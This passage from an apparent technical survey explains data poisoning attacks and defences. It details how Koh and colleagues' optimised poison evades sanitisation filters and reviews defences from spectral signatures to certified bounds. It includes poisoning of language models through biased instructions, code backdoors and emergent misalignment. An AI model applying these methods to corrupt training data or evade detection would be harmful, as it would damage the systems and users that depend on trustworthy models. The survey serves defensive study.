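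Text needs an extra step because the Enron classifier represents an email by its word counts, which must be whole numbers. Koh and colleagues optimise with fractional counts and then round at random, so that 0.1 becomes 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. This keeps the average count the same but raises its expected square from 0.01 to 0.1. Over thousands of words, the increase can push an email beyond the distance filter's limit. They therefore limit the expected squared distance after rounding, using a set of linear inequalities. They also add two or three copies of each rounded email to keep the poison clustered.

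### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, for two simple classifiers, an attacker can cluster the poison without losing any control over the model. The proof assumes that the victim trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, with a penalty on large parameters, and finds the exact minimum of the training loss. It also assumes that the filter is fixed and that the points it admits form a *convex* set for each class, meaning that any average of admitted points is also admitted. Under these assumptions, if some set of $n$ poisoned points makes the victim learn the parameters $\theta^*$, the attacker can get the same $\theta^*$ with at most $n$ points placed at two locations, one for each class.

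The proof starts from the condition that the gradient is zero at the minimum:

$$\lambda\theta^* + \sum_{z \in D} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*) + \sum_{z \in P} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*) = 0$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The poison appears only in the last sum. The penalty also ensures that the loss has a single minimum, so any other poison with the same gradient sum at $\theta^*$ produces the same model.

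In a support vector machine, a point $x$ with label $y$ (either 1 or −1) has the loss $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,\theta \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $-yx$ if the point violates the margin, and zero if it lies on the correct side, beyond the margin. The attacker can drop the points with zero gradient and replace the others in each class with copies of their average. For example, three poisoned points of one class at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) sum to (3, 3), so replacing them with three copies of (1, 1) leaves the total gradient unchanged. The average passes the filter because the set of points the filter accepts is convex, and it still violates the margin because the condition $y\,\theta \cdot x < 1$ is linear in $x$.

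For logistic regression, the size of each point's gradient also depends on its position, so the attacker needs a weighted average. Koh and colleagues show that, because of the shape of the logistic loss, the attacker needs no more copies than there were original points. To poison a support vector machine with $k$ classes, the attacker needs at most $k(k-1)$ distinct points, which is 90 for ten classes.

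For four of the five filters, the set of points that pass is convex. This isn't true of the nearest-neighbour filter, but clustered points pass it anyway. The assumption that the filter is fixed is less realistic, because the defender fits the filter to a mixture of clean and poisoned data, and moving the poison changes that mixture. Koh and colleagues argue that this usually helps the attacker, since clustering makes the poison look more normal. The theorem also allows fractional copies of poisoned points, which the attacker has to round to whole numbers in practice.

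The theorem makes the optimisation much smaller. On Enron, a 3% budget allows 124 poisoned emails with 5,116 word counts each, so the attacker would have to choose about 634,000 numbers. Using copies of just two distinct emails reduces this to 10,232. The attacker can add a little random noise to each copy to get past a defender who deletes exact duplicates.

### Three ways to find the points

The *influence attack* takes repeated steps along the implicit gradient, retraining the model each time and moving any point that has left $\mathcal{F}$ back to the nearest place inside. A support vector machine's loss is linear on either side of the margin, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives little guidance. Koh and colleagues therefore replace the loss with a smooth approximation. The attack still has to solve a linear system involving the Hessian at each step, and it can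 get stuck at a poor solution.

In the *KKT attack*, the attacker first chooses a model for the victim to learn. Koh and colleagues call its parameters *decoy parameters*, $\theta_d$. A good decoy makes many mistakes on test data but fits the clean training data fairly well, because a small amount of poison could not otherwise make it the best fit. To find decoys, they take test examples that the clean model fits badly, flip their labels, add several copies to the clean data and train on the result. They vary the number of examples and copies to get a range of decoys.

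The attacker then looks for poison that turns the decoy into the minimum of the training loss. With two distinct points, $z_+$ and $z_-$, this means solving

$$\min_{z_+,\, z_- \in \mathcal{F}} \; \big\lVert\, g + \epsilon_+ \nabla_\theta \ell(z_+, \theta_d) + \epsilon_- \nabla_\theta \ell(z_-, \theta_d) \,\big\rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient from the clean data and the penalty, and $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison in each class. If the result is zero, the poison cancels the clean gradient exactly and the victim learns the decoy. This is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) condition for a minimum, which gives the attack its name. The attacker doesn't need to retrain the model or use the Hessian while searching for the points. For a support vector machine with the amounts fixed, the problem is convex and standard software solves it quickly, so the attacker can try many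 decoys and several ways of dividing the poison between the classes.

Decoys also help poison pass the loss filter. Because the attacker knows roughly which model the defender will end up with, they can require the poison to have a low loss under that model. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, a more harmful decoy that the victim's model only approached sometimes did more damage than a less harmful one that it reached.

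The *min-max attack* changes the attacker's goal instead. If test data resemble the clean training data, the test loss is close to the clean training loss, and that is no larger than the training loss with the poison included. The attacker can therefore try to maximise the same loss that the victim minimises. When the loss is convex, the two problems combine into one (leaving out the penalty):

$$\min_\theta \left[\, \mathcal{L}(D, \theta) + \epsilon \max_{z \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(z, \theta) \,\right]$$

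where $\epsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. At each step, the attacker finds the admissible point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison and takes a training step on it.

The 2017 attack that the loss filter stopped looks for points with a high loss. These are easy to filter out, and they do little damage if the victim never learns to fit them. Koh and colleagues fixed this by accepting only points that have a low loss under a decoy model. The poison still has a high loss under the current model, but training on it pulls that model towards the decoy, where the poison's loss is low. With the other improvements unchanged, adding decoys raised the error on Enron from 10% to 23.7%.

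| Attack | Main saving | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | Final error on Enron | Final error on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Two points to optimise instead of 124 | 286 minutes | 18.3% | Too slow to run |
| KKT | No retraining or Hessian in the search for points | 27 seconds | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Min-max | No bilevel problem | 28 minutes | 23.7% | 29.2% |

The KKT attack was over 600 times faster than the influence attack, even though the influence attack used a graphics processor. The times are for reaching 17% error against the distance filter alone, while the final errors are for the filter that worked best. The table makes the min-max attack look slightly worse than it was, because the 28 minutes listed is the time it took to process its first decoy, which already gave an error of 23%. The influence attack reached about 21% error when Koh and colleagues refitted the filter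 during the attack.

The KKT and min-max attacks produce similar errors, and random rounding adds some noise, so the choice between them depends more on the attacker's goal. The min-max attack chooses labels as it runs, so it can handle many classes. It raised the error on all ten MNIST digits from 7.5% to 13.7%. But it works only for indiscriminate attacks, because it relies on the test data resembling the training data. The influence and KKT attacks can also target chosen inputs.

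### What the filters still prevent

The distance filter was essential, because without a limit on distance a single point can change the model as much as the attacker likes. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points. The loss filter lowered it by about as much on Enron, partly because rounding gave some of the poisoned emails a high loss. Removing the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters would have made no difference to the attack.

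Filtering helped only modestly, even when the defender used two filters together. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, combined the distance and slab filters on Enron. Poison raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them. The filters prevented about a fifth of the increase in error but slightly raised the error on clean data.

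Some datasets are hard to poison even when there is no filter. Suya and colleagues found that 3% poison raised the error on MNIST 1s and 7s by only 2.4 points, to 3.6%. Koh and colleagues had concluded that the slab filter did much to protect this dataset, because without it they reached 4% error with just 1% poison. Suya and colleagues say that earlier evaluations, including Koh and colleagues', generated invalid poisoned points, which might explain the difference.

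Suya and colleagues link a dataset's vulnerability to two ratios, both measured along the direction that the clean classifier uses to separate the classes. The first divides the gap between the class averages by the spread within each class, and was 6.25 for the 1s and 7s and 1.18 for Enron. The second divides the same gap by the range of positions open to the attacker, and was 0.23 for the digits and 0.01 for Enron. Adding the two filters to Enron raised the second ratio to 0.11 and left the first almost unchanged. This suggests that filters help mainly by narrowing the attacker's range, although the findings are presented as correlations. The error before poisoning was a poor predictor of how much poisoning would increase it. A dataset of census records called Adult started at 21.5% and rose by 3.2 points, while a version of Enron without its borderline emails started at 0.2% and rose by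 33.1 points.

### Assumptions that favour the attacker

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the defender's training procedure and the test set, and uses the test set to choose decoys and step sizes. Koh and colleagues assume all this because a defence should hold up against a well-informed attacker. But they measure the damage on the same test examples the attacker used, so their results may overstate the damage on new emails.

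Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the victim's training. In one test the victim made a single quick pass through the data instead of finding the exact minimum, and in another it used logistic loss. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage, because an attacker can keep the poison's loss low only under a model they can predict. Koh and colleagues suggest that the attacker leave a wider margin below the filter's threshold.

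All the victim models were linear and, unlike neural networks, had a single minimum for the attacker to move. There is less evidence for neural networks, although a loss filter barely affected Lu and colleagues' attack on a convolutional network.

The poison also only has to pass automatic filters. A person would probably notice a poisoned email, because its word counts may not match any grammatical text and its label may be wrong, but this matters less if the dataset is too large for anyone to read.

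### Why stronger regularisation can help the attacker

Stronger *regularisation*, the penalty on large parameters, often made poison more damaging on Enron, even though it limits how much any single training point can change the model. Koh and colleagues computed poison for a victim with a penalty of 0.09, then varied the victim's actual penalty from 0.009 to 0.9. When the victim used the distance filter, its error generally rose with the penalty. The filter uses only the points' positions, so it discarded the same points each time, and the change in error came from the training.

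Their explanation is that a heavily penalised model is less able to fit both the poison and the clean data. If it can't fit a cluster of strange points without changing its answers elsewhere, it fits the clean points less well. Some of the extra error may come from the penalty itself, which can make a model less accurate even on clean data.

The result is a reason for caution about using strong regularisation as a defence, but it doesn't mean that weak regularisation is always safer. With the penalty at 0.009, the influence attack produced less than 10% error, but the min-max attack still produced 22%. A stronger penalty also sometimes helped the loss filter catch more poison, because the final model was no longer the one the attacker had planned for. Koh and Liang's attack on the dog and fish classifier exploited overfitting, which regularisation should reduce, but these attacks on Enron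 evidently worked differently.

### Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

The loss filter looks effective against the 2017 min-max attack but much less effective against the version with decoys. Koh and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a defence with *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. They also say researchers should test attacks against defences, since poison that works on an undefended model may fail against a simple filter.

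Some researchers took this as a reason to give up on filtering. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) describes data sanitisation as easy to bypass and suggests bagging instead, which trains several models and combines their answers. Koh and colleagues doubted that a better model of normal data would solve the problem because, even if every poisoned point looks plausible, the attacker can choose many on the same side of the average and shift the result.

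Sever, a defence by Diakonikolas and colleagues, uses gradients to filter training data. The defender trains a model, computes the gradient of the loss on each training point and subtracts the average gradient. They then find the direction in which the gradients vary most, discard the points that lie furthest along it, retrain and repeat. Poison should stand out in this direction because it can change the model only if its gradients are large and point in a similar way. Clustering the poisoned points helps them pass the nearest-neighbour filter, but it also gives them nearly identical gradients, which is the kind of pattern Sever is designed to detect.

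Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron with the attacks by Koh and colleagues, under many settings. With 1% poison, the highest error under Sever was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other filters. With 3% poison, the highest error under Sever was 13.5%. Of the 48 attacks they examined, 42 never pushed the error above 7%, but six did much more damage. In those six, the first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so those emails had zero gradients and Sever could not detect them until the defender had removed other poison and retrained.

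A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six cases. But Diakonikolas and colleagues added that round after seeing the attacks succeed, and they decided how many points to remove using the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. The Enron attacks were designed to pass other filters, so an attacker who optimised poison against Sever might do better.

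## How do defenders protect deep networks against optimised poison?

Filters that work on an email's word counts are of little use for photographs and deep networks. A backdoor trigger can be a single pixel, and a clean-label attack changes an image by far less than the difference between two genuine photographs of frogs. Defenders therefore examine what the network computes from each image. Poison that changes the trained model leaves some trace in the network's features, its training gradients or the influence of individual examples. Some defenders instead alter the images or the training so that the poison stops working, without searching for it.

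### Neighbours with the wrong label

Feature collision gives a poisoned image of a frog the features of a target aeroplane, so the frog is surrounded by aeroplanes in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this to filter out poison in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training image, the defender finds the $k$ images with the nearest features, and discards the training image if its label isn't the most common one among them.

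If $n$ poisoned images surround the same target, each has at most $n-1$ poisoned neighbours, so any $k$ above $2n$ leaves them in the minority even if they all support each other. The defender doesn't know $n$ but can choose a large $k$, and Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the number of images in a class. If $k$ is much larger, the neighbourhood includes so many images from other classes that the filter starts discarding clean ones. The target's class also needs enough images to outvote the poison. The defence weakened when that class had less than 70% as many images as the others, and duplicating its images fixed the problem.

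Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against feature collision attacks, which used 50 poisoned images each, and convex polytope attacks, which used five. They counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence. The distance filter in the table discards images far from the centre of their class in feature space, and the one-class support vector machine discards images outside a boundary drawn around each class.

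| Defence | Feature collision: poison removed | Feature collision: attacks stopped | Convex polytope: poison removed | Convex polytope: attacks stopped | Accuracy in the convex polytope test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 100% | 510 of 510 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Distance filter | 395 of 800 | 50% | 509 of 510 | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 29.9% | 91.7% |
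| Adversarial training | Not reported | Not reported | Removes nothing | 98.6% | 85.2% |

Deep k-NN also discarded 0.6% of the clean images in the feature collision test and 4.3% in the convex polytope test. Convex polytope poison was evidently easy to detect, since the plain distance filter also caught almost all of it. However, that filter discarded 9.1% of the clean images.

The victims fine-tuned a network already trained on clean data, so the defender could compute features that the poison had not affected. A defender who trains from scratch on untrusted data has no such network. Features from a network trained on the poison may not help, because Shafahi and colleagues found that when the victim trained every layer, the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of other frogs.

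Peri and colleagues did not test the filter against an adaptive attack, and they warn that it may fail against poison that doesn't cluster around the target. MetaPoison and gradient matching both produce such poison. Geiping and colleagues found that their gradient matching poison was spread through feature space much like clean images, and that filtering worked little better than removing images at random.

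### A second group inside a class

In a simple backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of aeroplanes and labels them as birds. The bird class then contains both real birds and aeroplanes with the trigger. To classify those aeroplanes as birds, the network has to learn the trigger, so the trigger is more prominent in the network's features than in the pixels.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find the poison. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images in a class are poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned groups. The covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary across the whole class, is

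$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance only along the line between the two groups. Suppose each group has a variance of at most 1 in every direction and the groups are 11 units apart. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the term adds 5.7 to the variance along that line, so the line is easy to identify as the direction in which the features vary most. If only 1% are poisoned, it adds 1.2.

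The defender trains a network on all the data and finds this direction for each class. They score every image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction, discard the highest-scoring images and retrain from scratch. Sever does much the same with gradients instead of features, but Tran and colleagues found that methods like Sever could not reliably detect this poison. Their own method failed when they applied it to raw pixels.

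"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" proves that clean and poisoned examples can be separated if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. Detection can still succeed at shorter distances, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

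Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, using a pixel, an X or an L as the trigger and adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In the main results, the backdoor worked on 74–99.9% of test images before filtering and on 0–8.3% afterwards. A network trained on clean data gives up to 8% of those images the attacker's label, so the filter removed nearly the whole effect. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean features more varied.

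The filter discards some clean data along with the poison. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and discard one and a half times that number from every class, which is 375 images per class for a limit of 250. A trigger that the network learns poorly is harder to find. In the attack with the lowest success rate, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, although these were too few to bring the backdoor back.

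*Activation clustering* starts from the same idea. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) reduces the features of each class to a few dimensions, then splits the images into two clusters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that this produces two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison, for instance because it is unusually small. The overview also reports that the features of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

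Tran and colleagues tested their filter only on mislabelled poison that carried a visible mark, and they did not try an adaptive attack. Optimised poison evaded the filter much better in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the attacker keeps the labels correct and never shows the trigger in the training data. The poisoned images have features similar to those of the class they are labelled as. The researchers specified which class was poisoned and let the filter flag 135 images from a set of 800 that contained 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poison, and at best it flagged almost half. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

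Spectral signatures are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that process computer code. The backdoors it studied worked every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Making fragile poison fail

The faint pattern in a clean-label poisoned image works only if the victim's network responds to it much as the surrogate did. Small changes to the image can therefore stop the pattern from working, as random crops and flips did for most gradient matching poison. These changes are much less effective against mislabelled images, because cropping an image or adding noise doesn't correct its label. Defences that alter the images thus work best against clean-label poison, which a check of the labels would miss.

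An attacker who knows how a defender will change the training images can prepare for those changes, as Geiping and colleagues did by cropping and flipping the images while computing their poison. A defender therefore needs changes that are harder to prepare for, or a network that responds less to faint patterns.

*Adversarial training*, originally designed to stop evasion attacks, produces a network of the second kind. At each step, the defender looks for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed images with their correct labels. Peri and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8, and this stopped 98.6% of the convex polytope attacks. But it lowered accuracy from about 94% to 85%, a large loss for a defender who has no reason to fear evasion attacks. Training was also slower, because finding each change took 20 steps.

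In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning. During training, the defender treats some of the images in each batch as targets and alters others to make the network misclassify those targets. The network then trains on the altered images and the correctly labelled targets, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. Geiping and colleagues report that this defence withstood adaptive attacks and balanced protection and accuracy better than earlier defences. Training takes much more computation, because the defender has to run a small poisoning attack at every step.

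Defenders can also add noise to the images, which takes less computation. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) argues that poison creates small, sharp regions of high loss around the altered images, and that the network learns the attacker's pattern as training lowers the loss there. The defender computes the largest noise they can add to each image without changing the network's output much, then adds it along with random noise that varies during training. This smooths the sharp regions and, according to the paper, barely reduces accuracy.

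### Limiting or dropping unusual gradients

The defender can also leave the images alone and limit how much each one can change the model. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ in a batch of $B$ examples, the defender replaces the average gradient with

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \xi\right)$$

where $C$ is the maximum length allowed for one example's gradient and $\xi$ is random noise. The shortening is known as *clipping*. In a batch of 100, a poisoned point with a gradient of length 20 could shift the average by up to 0.2. With $C = 1$, it can shift it by no more than 0.01.

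Clipping works best against a few points with very large gradients, such as mislabelled examples or outliers. Gradient matching depends on the direction of the gradients and spreads its effect over hundreds of images, so clipping weakens it less. The defender then has to rely on added noise, which also hides the contributions of clean examples. When Geiping and colleagues tried this defence against their attack, enough noise to stop the poison also lowered accuracy considerably.

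Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons Are Created Equal*, drop suspicious training examples instead of limiting every example. They argue that when the changes to the pixels are small, only some of the poisoned images can get a gradient close enough to the target's to help the attack, and the gradients of those images end up isolated from the rest of their class. The defender therefore groups the training examples by gradient and, as training continues, drops any that have no others nearby. Most of the poisoned images that remain are too weak to help the attack.

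This defence does the opposite of Sever, which looks for poisoned points whose gradients are large and aligned. An attacker who knew about this defence could try to produce several poisoned points with similar gradients, much as Koh and colleagues used clusters to pass the nearest-neighbour filter. That may be difficult when the attacker can change each image only slightly, but it is an obvious attack to test.

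### Cleaning images with a generator

Defenders can remove poison with the same kinds of generative model that attackers have trained to make it. *PureGen* (2024) passes every training image through such a model before training, aiming to remove the attacker's pattern while preserving the picture. The defender doesn't need to know which images are poisoned or which attack produced them.

One version uses an *energy-based model*, a network $E$ that has learned to give a low score to realistic images and a high score to others. Starting from the training image, the defender repeats

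$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla_x E(x) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh random noise. The gradient makes the image more realistic, and the noise shakes it out of the exact position that the attacker chose. The other version uses a diffusion model. The defender adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and lets the model remove it again.

The denoising step matters more than the added noise. The diffusion model has learned what photographs look like, and it fills in the image with ordinary detail instead of the attacker's pattern. The noise would not be enough by itself. A pattern that changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8 has a total length of about 443. Random noise with a standard deviation of 16 per value looks much stronger, but it is spread over all directions. Its standard deviation along the pattern's direction is only 16, so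 a network that responds to the pattern can easily detect it through the noise.

The paper reports strong protection against gradient matching, bullseye polytope and a clean-label backdoor attack called Narcissus, with little loss of accuracy. It also reports that the generative models still worked when their own training data contained poison. This matters because a defender with a large trusted dataset might simply train the classifier on it.

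Purification also has limits. It can't correct a wrong label, and it may leave in a large trigger that looks like a real object, such as a sticker. More steps remove more of the poison but also more of the fine detail that the classifier needs. An attacker with a similar generative model could try to compute poison that survives purification, but differentiating through a long series of random steps would take far more computation than making poison that survives crops and flips.

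### Influence as a detector

A defender can use influence functions to trace a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Defenders have an advantage over attackers here because they know the actual model and how it was trained. But the ranking of examples can change from one training run to the next, and a defender who deletes the top examples and retrains may find that those examples mattered less than expected.

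Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, therefore treat influence as a statistical test. They ask how easily someone could tell whether an example was part of the training, given measurements that vary at random. Let $\alpha$ be the share of cases in which the example was included but the test concludes that it was not, and $\beta$ the share of the opposite mistake. The influence is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

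where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the test does no better than guessing, $\beta = 1 - \alpha$ and the influence is zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12.

Measuring this directly would take hundreds of training runs, so Panda and colleagues instead measure at many points within one run. At each saved version of the model, they compare the gradient on a test question with the gradients of two random batches, one of which includes the example. They also train a second model and subtract its measurements to remove trends unrelated to the example.

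To test f-INE, researchers added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with good replies. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the result increased its negative answers about Biden by 40% and about abortion by 60%. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier method that averages gradient similarity over the training run. f-INE's scores also varied less between runs.

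Averaging over training can hide an example that matters for only a small part of it. One poisoned example paired a request for a story about Biden's childhood with a reply that was only faintly negative. The example scored 0.04 with LESS and 2.64 with f-INE, because its gradient was very similar to the test question's at a few points in training and no more similar than usual at the rest.

Even so, a defender who deleted the top fifth would lose roughly 200 examples to remove a little over 30 poisoned ones, and nearly 20 poisoned examples would remain. The defender would also need to know the attacker's chosen subject, because the ranking depends on test questions about it. The main experiments used 100 saved versions of the model, and the results got worse with fewer. The poison was ordinary biased text, and Panda and colleagues did not report a test against an attacker who tries to keep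 the poison's influence low.

### Removing poison after training

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, did run such a test. They poisoned 5–20% of the examples used to fine-tune document-summarising models, using summaries that reversed the document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a social bias. A language model wrote some of these summaries, and none was optimised against the victim.

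The defender first estimates each example's influence on the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents and keeps the top fifth as suspects. They then run automatic checks for the four kinds of manipulation and flag any suspect that fails one. Finally, they *unlearn* the flagged examples by taking small training steps that raise the model's loss on them, stopping if the summaries of clean documents get noticeably worse.

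With 10% poison, the top fifth contained 71–86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. This supports the idea that poison tends to be influential. But the paper also reports that the full procedure found 84–94% of the poison. If the checks only cover the top fifth, they can't find more poison than it contains. The reported recall exceeds that limit for every model and attack, so the exact figures are not reliable.

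Unlearning removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average and hardly changed the quality of other summaries. It took 14 minutes, while retraining without the flagged examples took 18 minutes and removed all of the behaviour. Both also require 14 minutes to compute the influence estimates, so unlearning reduces the total time from 32 minutes to 28 but leaves some of the behaviour in place. Unlearning makes more sense for the larger language models in the study, where each round took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours. Training with clipped gradients, another defence in the study, removed only 59% of the behaviour.

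In the adaptive attack, the attacker spread the poison evenly over examples of high, medium and low influence, and the share of poison the defence found fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The results section reports 89.2% recovery after this attack, while the introduction gives 78–82% for adaptive attacks in general. An attacker can evidently hide some poison by making it less influential, but that poison presumably does less damage.

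Thota and Nilizadeh also propose a check for people who download a model and can't see its training data. The check makes small changes to the opening sentences of documents and measures how much more often the model leaves those sentences out of its summaries. The relative increase averaged 3.0 for clean models and at least 8.2 for poisoned ones. In the adaptive attack it was still 8.1, slightly above the threshold of 7.5.

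### A million examples in an hour

Influence estimates are of limited use as a filter if they take too long on a full dataset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the cost by leaving out most of the calculation. They compute gradients only in the last four blocks of a small language model and compress the gradient at each layer into two lists of 32 numbers, $u$ and $v$. The similarity of a training example $z$ and an example of bad behaviour $t$ is then

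$$s(z, t) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \big(u_z \cdot u_t\big)\big(v_z \cdot v_t\big)$$

They also drop the inverse Hessian, reasoning that the defender only needs a ranking. Koh and Liang found that leaving it out can make a harmful example look helpful, but doing so helped the method score all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors.

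They first tested it on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the model's harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%, so a filter based on the Qwen scores would discard a lot of secure code along with the insecure code.

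Reddy and colleagues then scored the examples in Tulu 3 by their similarity to a collection of unsafe replies, removed the most similar fifth and trained models on the rest. The table shows how often each model complied under GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string of text to a harmful request.

| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Fifth removed by a language-model judge | Fifth removed by gradient similarity |
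|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The judge rated how safe each example was, but its ratings hardly helped the three small models. Gradient similarity helped all three and barely reduced their general ability, even though the gradients came from a different, smaller model. On the largest model, gradient similarity was less than two percentage points better than the judge, and removing a random fifth of the examples was enough to achieve part of the improvement.

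Removing a fifth of the data discards almost 188,000 examples, some of which were included to make the model safer. The method removed about 40% of two subsets that consist largely of harmful requests and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. One removed example was a plain refusal of an illegal request. A refusal may resemble an unsafe reply simply because both concern the same subject.

Nobody had planted harmful examples in Tulu 3, so the experiment shows that the method can find data with an unwanted effect, but not that it can find poison from an attacker who is trying to evade detection. The defender also has to supply examples of the behaviour they fear. Reddy and colleagues argue that representation filters don't suit this kind of data, because the examples share neither a trigger nor a target label and don't form a separate cluster. They suggest using their way of computing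 gradients, which takes little compute, to run other defences on large language datasets, including one that removes examples with isolated gradients. The compute needed to calculate a gradient for every example has so far limited that defence.

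## Is there a limit to the damage a given amount of poison can do?

Researchers test most defences for deep networks against the attacks that exist at the time. An untried attack, or one that used to take too much compute, may still get through. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no poison within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. The proof covers every choice of poison within that budget, so a faster way of finding poison can't overturn it. But the proof's assumptions may not hold in practice, and the harm it allows may be large.

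### An upper bound from the filter

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found such a limit for a defender who filters the data and then trains a linear classifier. The attacker can only use points from $\mathcal{F}$, the set that passes the filter. For any parameters $\theta$, let

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in D}\ell(z,\theta) + \epsilon \max_{z \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(z,\theta)$$

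where $n$ is the number of clean points and $\epsilon$ the ratio of poisoned to clean points. This is the loss of $\theta$ if every poisoned point sits in the worst place the filter allows.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.04 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any admissible point. With 30% poison, its total loss is at most 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10, whatever the attacker does. The victim picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that model's total loss is also at most 0.10, and so is its loss on the clean points alone. Any model $\theta$ gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for the one that gives the lowest.

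The search also produces the 2017 min-max attack, which Koh and colleagues later improved with decoys. The lowest $U$ found during the search is the certificate, and the high-loss points are the poison. For a convex loss and a fixed filter, the gap between the training loss this attack causes and this upper bound shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. When the gap is small, no other attack could raise the training loss much further.

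Steinhardt and colleagues turn this into a limit on test loss by assuming that the test loss is close to the loss on clean training data, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean points. The calculation also requires the clean data, which a defender already under attack doesn't have, so they recommend using the calculation to compare defences at the design stage.

They first tested a filter that is given the true centre of each class and combines the distance and slab rules. With 30% poison, they certified that the error would stay below 7% on MNIST 1s and 7s and below 10% on the dog and fish images. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. On IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The bound was much looser on text because it doesn't account for the fact that the attacker's word counts must be whole numbers.

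A real defender has to estimate the class centres from poisoned data, which makes the filter much weaker. With 30% poison, the attack moved a class centre far enough to rotate the slab, and the error on the 1s and 7s rose to 40%. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the damage would be small.

None of these guarantees apply to deep networks. They depend on the victim finding the model with the lowest total loss, but an attacker might be able to steer a deep network's training into a bad local minimum instead.

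### Splitting the data and taking a vote

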